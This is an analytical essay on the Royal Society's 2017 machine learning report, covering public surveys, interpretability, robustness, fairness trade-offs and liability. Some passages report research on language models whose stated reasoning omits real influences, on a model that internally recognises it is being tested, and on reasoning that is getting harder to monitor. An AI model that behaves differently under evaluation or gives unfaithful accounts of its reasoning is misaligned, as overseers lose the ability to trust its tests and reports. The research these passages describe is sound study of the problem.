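# Peter Donnelly's 2017 Royal Society report on machine learning: interpretability, bias, work and public trust

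## The report, its chair and the public survey behind it

The Royal Society, the United Kingdom's academy of science, published *Machine learning: the power and promise of computers that learn by example* on 25 April 2017. The policy report is about these systems and what the British government, schools, businesses and research funders should do as they spread. Two of its six chapters concern society. One covers public attitudes, data, fairness and jobs, and the other covers research that might ease public worries.

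Peter Donnelly, then Professor of Statistical Science at Oxford and director of the university's Wellcome Trust Centre for Human Genetics, chaired the working group of fourteen experts who oversaw the project. The report is the work of the group and, in part, of the Society, whose staff helped to produce it and whose Council approved it. Four outside referees checked its technical content and presentation. Donnelly's comments in his own name are brief. In the Centre for Human Genetics' press release *Machine learning requires careful stewardship says Royal Society* (2017), he said that photo tagging, voice commands and card-fraud checks gave only a first hint of the technology's power, and that much work remained to make sure people shared the benefits.

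The Society launched the project in November 2015 to examine what machine learning could do over the next 5 to 10 years and the obstacles it faced. Donnelly gave the same time frame in April 2017, so late 2026 is near the end of the period he and the group were considering.

Several members had ties to the companies building the technology. Demis Hassabis ran DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, which he had founded. Three academics took company posts while the project was under way: Yee-Whye Teh at DeepMind in August 2016, Neil Lawrence at Amazon in September 2016, and Zoubin Ghahramani at Uber in March 2017, a month before publication. Hermann Hauser had co-founded an investment firm, Amadeus Capital Partners. The list also includes a professor of law, Roger Brownsword, but nobody with the title of economist. According to the appendix, which gives the company posts with their dates,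 members acted as individuals and declared potential conflicts of interest. These ties don't make the group's reasoning bad, but people who build machine learning systems have an obvious reason to prefer more research to more restriction. The report's central argument moves from public worries to research funding, so that step needs careful scrutiny.

### Learning from examples

In ordinary programming, a person writes the rules that the computer follows. In machine learning, a person sets a task and supplies examples, called training data, and the system works out from them how to do the task.

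The Royal Society used the email spam filter as one example of machine learning. Hand-written rules, such as blocking any message that contains "prize", would catch some genuine messages, and spammers would soon change their wording to avoid them. A machine learning filter instead learns from messages that people have already marked as spam or genuine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "prize" appears in 120 of the spam messages and 3 of the genuine ones. About 98% of the messages containing the word are spam, so the system treats it as strong evidence of spam, though not proof. It does the same for thousands of other words, sender names and features, and combines the evidence to sort each new message. When a user moves a message out of the spam folder, that correction becomes another example for the filter to learn from.

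A filter like this depends on the messages it learned from. If none were in Welsh, it would have little basis for sorting a Welsh message. The working group called such systems "narrow AI" because each learns a particular function, and it largely set aside the question of human-level intelligence.

### What people thought in 2016

Very little evidence on British attitudes to machine learning existed when the project began, so the Society commissioned research from the polling company Ipsos MORI. The company interviewed 978 people aged 15 and over at home across Great Britain between 22 January and 8 February 2016, and weighted the answers to match the population. *Public views of Machine Learning* (Ipsos MORI, 2017) gives the full results.

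Only 9% of respondents had heard the term "machine learning", and 3% felt they knew at least a fair amount about it. Yet 89% had heard of at least one of eight applications that the interviewers described. Interviewers also read out a short case for the technology and a short case against it, then asked whether the benefits or the risks were greater. The benefits seemed greater to 29% and the risks to another 29%, while 36% called them equal and 7% did not know. In a 2014 survey by the same company, 55% saw more benefit than harm in science in general. The working group's section on the public gives the awareness figures but omits the split on benefits and risks.

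The even split conceals very different opinions of particular uses:

| Use described by the interviewer | Benefits greater | Equal | Risks greater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition on CCTV to catch criminals | 61% | 18% | 15% |
| Speech recognition and answering questions | 54% | 27% | 13% |
| Analysing medical records to help diagnosis | 40% | 23% | 30% |
| Robots helping in the home, e.g. with older people | 38% | 28% | 28% |
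| Driverless vehicles | 27% | 22% | 45% |
| Adverts and websites chosen from browsing habits | 24% | 40% | 28% |
| Military robots that make their own decisions | 22% | 23% | 48% |
| Stock-market investing | 18% | 31% | 41% |

These are first reactions, many from people who had learned what the term meant only minutes earlier. Ipsos MORI also ran a public dialogue, in which people learn about a subject, question experts and discuss it at length, to find out how opinion develops with more information. It held weekend events in London (28 people) and Birmingham (27) in March 2016. Two shorter evening groups met in Oxford (10 people, recruited for their familiarity with technology) and Huddersfield (8, recruited because they relied heavily on public services). The participants worked through eight case studies on health, social care, marketing, transport, finance, crime, education and art.

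Ipsos MORI said that the dialogue, with 73 participants, could not show how common an opinion was, though it can show why people hold one. The dialogue and the survey also need to be compared with care because they used different examples. On crime, the survey asked about facial recognition and the dialogue about predicting where offences would occur. On finance, the survey asked about investing in shares, and the dialogue about spotting fraud and warning customers whose balance was low. A separate online panel of 244 volunteers, which the Society also used to test its explanatory materials, ranked predictive policing joint last for usefulness with driverless cars. Machine learning in policing could therefore rank top or bottom depending on how the police used it.

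People's concerns fell into four themes. The first was harm, such as a driverless car crashing or a patient getting a wrong diagnosis. The second was replacement. People feared that machines would take jobs, and that relying on machines would erode skills such as map-reading. The third was that services would become impersonal, with robots replacing carers, or that people would lose experiences they valued, such as driving. The fourth was restricted choice. A system might put someone in the wrong category and limit what they could do, or show them only the opinions and products they already liked.

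The seriousness of these concerns depended on how the technology was used. Participants asked who was using it and why, who would benefit, whether it was necessary, and whether a person would remain involved in the decision. They had little interest in the algorithms, which they tended to think of as neutral, and worried instead about the motives of the people behind an application. One participant in Huddersfield saw a supermarket loyalty card as a problem once the shop passed the data to a doctor and an insurer restricted cover as a result.

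### The argument from public confidence

On this evidence the Royal Society's working group built the argument that ties its social chapters together. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Continued public confidence is central to the success of machine learning, and so to getting its benefits.
2. An undesirable use in one area could undermine confidence in other areas.
3. Technical research can address the things that worry the public.
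4. Funding bodies should therefore support research in seven areas: interpretability (whether people can understand how a system reached its output), robustness (whether it keeps working when conditions change), privacy, fairness, causality (telling causes from mere correlations), human-machine interaction, and security.

The group added that this support should not crowd out other machine learning research.

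For the first step the group drew on experience with other new technologies, where early adoption had not guaranteed lasting support. It offered the second as a risk, with no case to back it up. That second step matters more than its one sentence suggests, because it turns a careless insurer or police force into everybody's problem. It also fits poorly with the dialogue. People who judge each use separately, and who think the underlying technology neutral, have no particular reason to turn against cancer screening because a share-trading program misbehaved. (If confidence does spill over in this way, the group's preference for regulating sector by sector becomes harder to defend, too.)

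The third step is the weakest. The group wrote that active research was already addressing each of the four themes, which is plausible for some of them. Better testing makes a crash less likely, and work on fairness bears directly on people's fear of landing in the wrong category. But if a council replaces home visits with a robot, the older person has fewer visitors even if the robot is safe, secure and easy to understand. A more interpretable algorithm also wouldn't stop a supermarket from selling its customers' data. Many of the participants' fears were about what organisations would decide to do, while the seven research areas are mostly about how systems behave. The group also proposed a new framework for governing data, ethics training for postgraduates and more contact between researchers and the public, but its case for the research programme rests on the claim that research will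 raise confidence.

Confidence is an odd target because people may trust a system more or less than it deserves. Whether they are right to trust it depends on how the system performs and how the organisation running it behaves. Ipsos MORI found that participants generally assumed that experts understood the algorithms and that nobody would go on using one that did not work, though nobody had shown them evidence for this. A careful audit that exposes a biased lending system, meanwhile, may lower public confidence while leaving people better informed and, once the lender fixes the fault, better served.

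Most of the seven research areas would help make systems trustworthy, which is a good reason to fund them even if public opinion does not change. The working group's stated reason was their effect on "social acceptability" and hence on public confidence. Taken strictly, that reason would favour research that reassures the public over research that finds faults. Nothing in the research chapter suggests that the group wanted this, and participants said that testing and strong evidence of safety would give them confidence in risky uses.

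### The premises against later surveys

AI use has spread, but confidence has not kept pace. The British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) surveyed 30,698 adults between November 2025 and March 2026 and found that 59% had used generative AI, which produces text or images on request, in the previous three months. When asked about the risks of AI, 74% picked inaccurate information, 69% privacy and security, and 63% job losses. Only 35% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in big technology companies to keep personal data safe, compared with 73% for the National Health Service.

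Familiarity with AI does not seem to be reducing the public's doubts. Ipsos' *The British reserve*, on the British results of a 32-country survey, found that the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks in products using AI fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026. Half of Britons said they used AI tools that they did not fully trust. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI* likewise describes people who had good experiences with AI but still worried about its effects on society.

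If success means adoption, the first premise is too strong, because tens of millions of people use a technology they have serious doubts about. They may do so partly because they can check its output. In the Ipsos survey, 74% of Britons did not trust AI outputs enough to use them without checking. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's draft can rewrite it or discard it. Distrust does keep some people away. A third of the non-users who answered DSIT's survey online gave worries about privacy or security as a reason, but the most common reason was a preference for doing things without AI.

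The premise seems more plausible for systems that organisations apply to people who have not chosen them. Horton's *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025) reported on a poll of more than 2,000 adults for the innovation charity Nesta, in which 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly and 41% thought AI dangerous and wanted it kept out of the public sector. Ministers have to take that opposition into account. Even here, people can only withdraw support from something they know about. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of 3,513 UK residents carried out with the Alan Turing Institute in late 2024, found that only 18% had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for welfare benefits. Once the idea was explained to them, 59% were concerned about it. A government could use such a system for years without public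 confidence having any effect, which is another reason to care whether the system deserves trust.

The same survey bears on the second premise, that damage spreads. Between the 2022/23 and 2024 rounds, concern rose while perceived benefits stayed stable for most technologies. Of the six uses covered in both rounds, benefits outweighed concerns for five in 2022/23 and three in 2024. Rising concern across several uses is roughly what we would expect from spillover, but we would also expect it if the arrival of ChatGPT had made people warier of everything called AI, and we can't distinguish between these explanations from the survey.

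Opinion still varies by use. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, analysed the same data (so this is not a second, independent survey) and scored each use from −3, all concern, to +3, all benefit. Detecting cancer risk from scans scored 1.3 among the most left-wing third of respondents and 1.4 among the most right-wing third, while driverless cars scored −0.7 with both. Police facial recognition was again near the top and driverless cars near the bottom, much as in 2016, although the questions were different. But the averages hide differences between groups. Police facial recognition concerned 39% of the public but 57% of Black respondents. The finding that people judge machine learning by its use has held up very well, better than the working group's spillover premise.

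People asked for rules more often than for any technical measure. When the Ada Lovelace Institute asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 72% chose laws and regulation, up from 62% in the earlier round, and 65% chose procedures for appealing against an AI's decision. Sippy and colleagues found support for regulation equally high on the left and the right. In a later poll for the institute, reported in CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*, 89% backed an independent regulator with enforcement powers. These figures probably overstate support for regulation somewhat. The institute campaigns for binding rules, as Parker (2025) did on its behalf that December in *Great (public) expectations*, and it is easy to favour a regulator when the question mentions no drawbacks.

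But the working group had a similar result in its own evidence. In the 2016 survey, Ipsos MORI asked people to pick one role for government. Private development under rules, without public money, attracted 37%, and public funding for research attracted 34%. Since nobody could choose both, some of the second group may well have wanted rules too. Research funding appealed most to people who thought the benefits greater than the risks, 43% of whom chose it. Those who thought the risks greater, whose confidence the working group hoped to secure, leaned towards regulation, with 46% choosing private development under rules.

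Research and regulation complement each other. In the 2024 survey, 61% said they would be more comfortable if they could get information on how an AI system had made a decision about them. Parliament can require a bank or a benefits office to provide that information, but whether anyone can extract it from the system is a technical question, the one the working group put first among its seven.

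## Interpretability, verification and robustness

A bank or a benefits office can explain the decisions of some kinds of systems but not others. Many of the most accurate systems are neural networks, which are made of layers of small computing units. Each unit combines signals from the layer below and passes a result upward, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the final outputs are mostly right. What the network has learned is spread across all those connections, so people can check its answers but struggle to say why it gave them. The Royal Society's working group called such systems black boxes for this reason.

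Interpretability means that people can understand a system, verification means checking by test or proof that it performs as required, and robustness means that it keeps performing well when conditions change. A system can have one without the others. A neural network might sort ten thousand test emails almost perfectly while nobody can say why it rejected any of them. A hand-written rule that blocks emails containing "prize" is easy to understand, but it fails as soon as spammers write "pr1ze".

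The working group gave three reasons for wanting interpretable systems. People who understand a system can predict how it will behave in untested situations. Its developers can find and fix its faults, including bias. And society may decide that an organisation owes people an explanation when it makes an important decision against them. A single explanation is unlikely to serve all these purposes. The Royal Society's follow-up briefing, *Explainable AI* (2019), points out that developers need to know how a system behaves in general, while a rejected loan applicant wants to know about one decision.

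Publishing the code would help neither of them much. The spam filter's code counts words in two piles of messages and combines the results. The word "prize" appears nowhere in it, because the weight on that word comes from the training data. The same code, trained on a lottery company's mail, might treat "prize" as a sign of a genuine message. The working group rightly concluded that releasing code could not settle questions of transparency by itself. Companies now publish even the learned connection strengths of many large language models (the systems behind chatbots), but researchers still have to run experiments to find out why those models answer as they do.

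### The pneumonia patients with asthma

The working group's example of a fault that interpretability exposed came from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a mid-1990s project that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate method, which produced readable if-then rules, included a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

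The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate was below average. The models had data on the asthma and the outcome but not on the care in between, so they associated asthma with survival. A hospital that relied on such a model would have sent these patients home without the treatment that had made them low-risk.

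The researchers could simply delete the asthma rule. They were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew ways to correct it there too, such as retraining without the asthma patients. But they dropped the networks because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For instance, pregnant patients might also have received intensive treatment that made them look safe to send home. The project used logistic regression instead, a simpler method that gives each feature of a patient a fixed weight. The working group's summary omits the important detail that the researchers found the fault through a different, readable model trained on similar patients, not by inspecting the networks.

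Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a method called GA2M, which stays readable while fitting more complicated patterns. It adds up a separate score for each feature and for a few pairs of features:

risk score = baseline + sum of f(feature) + sum of f(feature, feature)

The method learns each f from the data as a curve or a coloured map, which a doctor can inspect separately. The total converts directly to a probability. A total of −2.2 means about a 10% chance of death, and one more point raises that to about 23%. Being under 50 subtracts roughly a quarter of a point, and being over 85 adds about a third. A doctor who distrusts the asthma score can set it to zero without changing the others.

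They trained the models on 9,847 patients, using 46 features, and tested them on another 4,352. They did the same for a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Their measure of accuracy, AUC, is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died (or returned) than to a random patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

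| Method | Readable? | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM (single features only) | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

GA2M came first on pneumonia and practically tied for first on readmission, but the comparison did not include a neural network. The 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, which would put them level with GA2M or slightly ahead. GA2M also learned the asthma pattern. It assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as well, two patterns the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier or more aggressive care explained these patterns too.

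### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

The working group gave the decision tree, which sorts cases using a series of simple questions, as its example of an interpretable method. Neural networks are often more accurate, and a tree that tried to match them might need many thousands of rules, too many for anyone to follow. The group asked whether someone should have to choose openly between accuracy and transparency, and who that should be, but did not answer.

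Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that trying to explain black boxes was a mistake, likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that designers should build interpretable models from the start. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the stronger claim that it is unclear whether a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box. It adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model.

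The hospital results support Rudin, but they come from data in tables, with columns such as age and heart rate that already mean something to a doctor. An image is a grid of pixels, and a curve showing the effect of one pixel would be no use to anybody. The Royal Society's 2019 briefing likewise found that the two kinds of model can perform about equally well on some structured problems, while others need black box methods. Still, lending, benefits and the prediction of reoffending mostly involve tables, and those are decisions for which people want reasons. Anyone who proposes a black box for them should have to show that a readable model does worse. ("Readable" is relative, though. The readmission model had 4,456 terms, and a doctor could realistically look only at those that mattered most for each patient.)

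The briefing describes citizens' juries held in 2018, in which jurors preferred accuracy to explanation in healthcare but wanted explanations in criminal justice, where people might need to challenge a decision. Their preference for accuracy in healthcare could have been harmful in the pneumonia case. The neural network was the more accurate model, but its accuracy was measured on patients who had already received the care that it might have led hospitals to withhold.

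### Explaining a black box

When a simple model is not adequate, developers can divide a task into stages and make the output of each stage readable. DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital did this in a project on more than 14,000 retinal scans, according to the Royal Society's briefing. One neural network marks features such as haemorrhages on a map of the scan, and another uses the map to suggest a diagnosis. A doctor can check the map and disagree with it, but both networks remain black boxes, so the doctor cannot see how the first one identified the features. The working group warned that this approach would not suit every task, and it seems to require an intermediate output that people can recognise.

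Another approach is to train one system purely for accuracy and a second to explain it, for example by testing how far a prediction moves when one input changes. The working group worried that the explanation would only approximate the original system and could create false confidence. Suppose a lender's model relies on postcode, and applicants from the postcodes it marks down also tend to have short employment records. An explanatory model could reproduce nearly all the decisions from employment alone. The lender would then tell rejected applicants that their employment records were the reason, without mentioning postcode.

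Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have developed a version of this idea that produces explanations in ordinary English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe the numbers that make up the model's internal state, and another copy to rebuild those numbers from the description alone. Training favours informative descriptions because the numbers can't be rebuilt well from a description that leaves out too much. It doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. When they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model was internally treating its situation as a test but its output did not state this.

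The working group's most elaborate suggestion was a system that people could question about its reasoning. The group foresaw that speech might be ambiguous and that the system would need an underlying ability to explain itself. Anyone can now ask a chatbot for its reasons, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but there is still the problem that the stated reasons may not be the real ones.

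Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, planted hints in 498 multiple-choice questions and picked out the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Across 12 models, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in between 39.7% and 89.9% of those cases. For hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with the user, the rate was 53.9%. The exact figures are uncertain. Young had found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Planted hints are also artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. For instance, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, giving a different argument each time.

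Some of the reasoning steps a model writes have no effect on its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) examined 16 models and found that, in the general-purpose ones, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary to the answer. In o4-mini, which OpenAI trained specifically to reason, 74% to 88% of the steps were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% were on medical questions. Readers may not be able to tell which steps are unnecessary, so *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares how important a step seems with how important it is.

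Written reasoning is still useful to an auditor with thousands of transcripts, who will find many improper influences even if the transcripts omit a third of them. It is much weaker evidence for a single rejected applicant, who cannot tell whether the reasons given in their case are the real ones.

Models' written reasoning may also be getting less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's team has turned from the long project of fully explaining neural networks to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activity and investigating why they misbehave.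 *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues, announced a similar change at Google DeepMind in December 2025.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is more hopeful about interpretability overall. Researchers had found almost no interpretable units in the last layer of InceptionV1, a well-known image model. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, Cammarata could easily interpret at least 99% of them. If this holds generally, the working group was too pessimistic in describing knowledge as scattered across a network. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what each unit responds to is not enough to explain why a large model turned down a loan.

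### Testing and its limits

Developers usually verify a machine learning system by training it on part of the data and testing it on the rest, as Caruana and colleagues did with a 70:30 split. This shows whether the system has merely memorised its examples. But the test only covers cases like those in the data, and the working group described two ways real use can differ.

The system may meet conditions that the test data did not include. In the pneumonia study, the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so "low risk" was the right answer for those with asthma, and a network that gave it would have scored well. Conditions would have changed only once hospitals began to act on the predictions. In a talk, Caruana (2017) described an imaginary model with data on a million patients and an AUC of 0.95 on the test set, and said it would not be safe to use until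 a human expert could understand and edit it. The working group recommended drawing training and test data from as broad a range as possible. This is generally good advice, but data from more hospitals that rushed asthma patients to intensive care would only have strengthened the misleading pattern.

Some systems also keep learning after release. A spam filter that adjusts to every correction will, after a month, differ from the one its developers tested, and spammers will have changed their messages in response to it. Nick Jennings, a member of the working group, told MPs in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) that engineers could largely prove the safety properties of fixed software if they were willing to invest in the tools. He said nobody really knew how to do this in general for systems that adapt.

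One remedy that the working group described is to train for the worst case. Ordinary training looks for the system with the lowest average error. Worst-case training looks for the system whose largest error, across a chosen set of conditions, is as small as possible. The usual formula is:

min_θ max_{s∈S} L(θ, s)

Here θ stands for the system's adjustable numbers, S for the set of conditions, and L(θ, s) for the system's error under condition s. The "max" finds the condition with the largest error, and the "min" finds the θ that makes this largest error as small as possible.

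Suppose 95% of a hospital's eye scans come from a new scanner and 5% from an old one. System A misreads 2% of scans from the new scanner and 30% from the old one, an average of 3.4%. System B misreads 6% from each. Ordinary training would select A because its average error is lower. Worst-case training would select B because it does better on the old scanner, even though it makes three times as many mistakes as A on the scanner the hospital nearly always uses. The working group warned of this drawback, saying that an overly cautious system could perform poorly in typical conditions.

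Researchers now routinely use worst-case training to protect image classifiers against attackers who make tiny changes to a picture to cause an error. This usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary pictures, and it protects only against the conditions chosen for training, so training against altered pixels does not prepare a system for fog. Nobody would have included a hospital that sent its asthma patients home among those conditions unless they already knew about the problem.

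The working group's other remedy was a system that compares its surroundings with the conditions of its training and, if they do not match, raises an alert or acts more cautiously. For example, a spam filter might deliver a message in Welsh with a warning instead of classifying it. Developers can build such detectors, but not reliable ones for every situation, because a detector has to be trained to identify the differences that matter using only familiar examples. A detector would also have missed the asthma problem, because the patients would have looked just like those in the training data. Their treatment had changed, but the data did not include it.

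Language models have added a difficulty that the working group did not mention. Tests show how a system will behave in real use only if it behaves the same way in both, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audit gives some reason to doubt that it does. A model that internally represents that it is being tested may behave differently when it isn't. The researchers discovered this by examining the model's internal state, so in this case verification depended on interpretability.

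### Who answers for a decision

Participants in the 2016 public dialogue generally wanted a "human in the loop", a person who makes or approves the final decision, wherever the consequences were serious. They saw no need for one when a system chose adverts or films. A doctor would probably have questioned a recommendation to send home someone with both pneumonia and asthma. If the combination of conditions had been less obvious and the system had given no reasons for its prediction, the doctor would have had little basis for questioning it. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Interpretable machine learning* (2020) warns that some people follow a system's advice without using their own knowledge, while others reject good advice because it came from a machine. An interpretable system gives the human in the loop a better chance of avoiding both mistakes.

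In the 2016 survey, the most common answer to who should be held responsible when machine learning goes wrong was the organisation that the operator and the machine work for, chosen by 32%. Only 3% chose the machine. The working group listed several legal models without choosing between them. Under the Bolam test, a court would ask whether a reasonable human professional would have acted as the system did. Strict liability would make someone pay for the harm done by, say, a driverless car even if nobody had been careless. The law could also treat a system rather like a dangerous dog, for which another party is liable. Strict liability seems to suit black boxes best, because the victim does not have to find out why the system acted as it did.

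The working group also observed, correctly, that people cannot always explain their own decisions. But institutions provide second opinions, audits and appeals for important human decisions, as the Royal Society's 2019 briefing noted in response. Automated decisions need something similar, and an appeal is hard to make without knowing the reasons for the decision.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, gives people some claim to those reasons. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone, and it lets that person demand human intervention and contest the result. Articles 13 to 15 require "meaningful information about the logic involved". The working group thought that the Regulation implied a "right to an explanation", but lawyers were divided. Recital 71, in the introductory text, mentions such a right,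 but recitals are not legally binding. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology reported in 2020 that some academics therefore doubted whether anyone could enforce it. Experts also objected that the rules cover only fully automated decisions, and few significant decisions are fully automated. A rejected applicant could therefore lose the right to an explanation if a human was involved in the decision, as the public wanted.

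The EU's Court of Justice settled much of the dispute on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court found a right to an explanation in Article 15 itself, so the right no longer depends on the recital. The customer could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data, and a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests. The ruling does not bind British courts, because the UK had already left the EU.

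The words "actually applied" set a demanding standard for black boxes. If a lender blamed an applicant's employment record when its system had used the postcode, the explanation would fail to meet that standard even if it was clear.

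## Bias, privacy and who should regulate

A lender can truthfully explain why it refused a loan and still have refused for a bad reason. The Royal Society's working group described two sources of unfairness in machine learning, and a remedy that works for one can have serious drawbacks when applied to the other.

A system may learn prejudice from the people whose decisions it is trained on. The group's example was software that screens job applications. It learns from past applications that managers marked "reject" or "shortlist", looking for features that the shortlisted ones share. If the managers favoured men, perhaps without realising it, the software learns to favour them too. It accurately reflects the managers' choices, but the employer wanted to know who would be good at the job.

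Unfairness can also come from a real pattern. The group imagined a system that finds older applicants more likely to default on a mortgage, other things being equal. Prejudice didn't produce this pattern, and a lender that ignores it will probably lose some money. Society may still decide that rejecting applicants for their age is discrimination.

It can be hard to tell which problem a dataset has. Suppose a lender's staff overlook late payments in one district and record every one in another. The records would show a difference in borrowers' reliability that came partly from the staff's record-keeping. The group used the term "ascertainment bias" for distortion that comes from how people collect data.

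### Deleting the attribute

The working group explained that withholding age, sex or ethnicity from a system may not be enough to prevent bias, because other data can act as surrogates. Suppose 90 of 100 applicants from group A live in the south of a city, and 90 of 100 from group B live in the north. A system that approves everyone in the south and no one in the north will approve 90 people from group A and 10 from group B, even though its data doesn't include group membership.

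Deleting the address as well would still leave occupation, years of education and parents' birthplaces, which the group listed as possible surrogates for race. Some of these have legitimate uses. For example, a person's job is relevant to whether they can repay a loan. Deleting data on ethnicity also makes bias harder to find. A readable model might expose a surrogate, but a bank without that data can't compare its approval rates for different ethnic groups.

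The working group's stronger remedy was to allow only systems whose outputs are demonstrably uncorrelated with the protected attribute. The group said researchers still had to learn how to build such systems. With two groups and a yes-or-no output, zero correlation means approving the same share of each group.

If 80 of 100 applicants in group A and 60 of 100 in group B would repay, a perfect predictor approves exactly those 140 people. It still fails the test because its approval rates are 80% and 60%. A lender could pass by approving 70 from each group, but even if it knew exactly who would repay, it would have to refuse 10 people in group A who would have repaid and accept 10 in group B who would not. The lender would lose money on both, and the 10 borrowers who default may lose their homes.

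In the hiring example, equal rates could make the system more accurate. If men and women are equally able, but managers shortlisted 40% of the men and 20% of the women, shortlisting 30% of each corrects for the managers' prejudice. In the mortgage example, the records show who actually repaid, so equal rates make the lender's decisions less accurate. Equal rates may still be justified, for instance if group B repays less often because employers underpay its members. But the lender is then making up for an injustice that happened elsewhere, and somebody has to decide who should bear the cost. The working group did not discuss that cost.

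### Fairness criteria that conflict

Other definitions of fairness compare a system's mistakes, or the meaning of its scores, across groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, considers systems that give each person a score, such as a probability of repaying. It examines three conditions, which in lending terms are:

- In each group, 70% of the people who score 0.7 repay, and likewise for every other score. This is calibration.
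- People who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
- People who would default have the same average score in both groups.

A fair lender might want all three. They can hold together only if the groups have equal repayment rates or the predictions are perfect. Calibration implies that the scores in each group add up to the number of people who will repay, which is 80 in group A and 60 in group B. Let y be the average score of those who would repay and x the average score of those who would default. The other two conditions make x and y the same in both groups, so:

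80y + 20x = 80

60y + 40x = 60

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which means that the system has predicted every case perfectly.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a related result about predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. In lending terms, it rests on this equation:

F = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of a group who would repay, v the share of approved applicants who repay, m the share of good payers whom the lender refuses, and F the share of defaulters whom it approves. If p differs between two groups, an imperfect system cannot have the same v, m and F for both. The lender below has equalised v and m:

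| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Approved | 80 | 60 |
| Approved applicants who repay (v) | 72 of 80, or 90% | 54 of 60, or 90% |
| Good payers refused (m) | 8 of 80, or 10% | 6 of 60, or 10% |
| Defaulters approved (F) | 8 of 20, or 40% | 6 of 40, or 15% |

The lender could lower F to 15% in group A by approving only 3 of its 20 defaulters. But then 96% of approved applicants in group A would repay, against 90% in group B, so approval would no longer indicate the same chance of repayment in both groups.

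The same arithmetic is more troubling in a criminal court. If "approved" means "flagged as likely to reoffend" and "would repay" means "would reoffend", the system wrongly flags 40% of the people in group A who would not reoffend, but only 15% of those in group B. If judges treat flagged defendants more harshly, the errors do the most harm to people in group A who would not have reoffended.

Both results were available before April 2017, but the working group's chapters on society and research discuss neither. The omission is serious because the group hoped that technical advances might solve some of these problems "instead of relying on other regulatory mechanisms". Research can make the conflict less severe by reducing the total number of errors, but it can't determine which kinds of error should be equally common in each group, so the lender will make that choice if legislators and courts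 don't.

### A hiring case in court

Software that screens job applications, one of the group's examples, is now the subject of an American lawsuit. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software employers use to screen applicants. He claimed that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026), and that it blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

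Workday argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge found this "odd" for a company based there and said the argument would instead expose Workday to the laws of all 50 states. In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the discrimination claims, according to Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. The ruling lets the claims proceed but is not a finding that the software is biased.

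A biased hiring system shared by 100 employers can deny an applicant 100 jobs, where a prejudiced manager could deny them one. Applicants see only their own rejections. To show that age or ethnicity affected the decisions, directly or through other information linked to them, someone has to compare the results of many applicants, and the companies hold that data.

### What other data reveal

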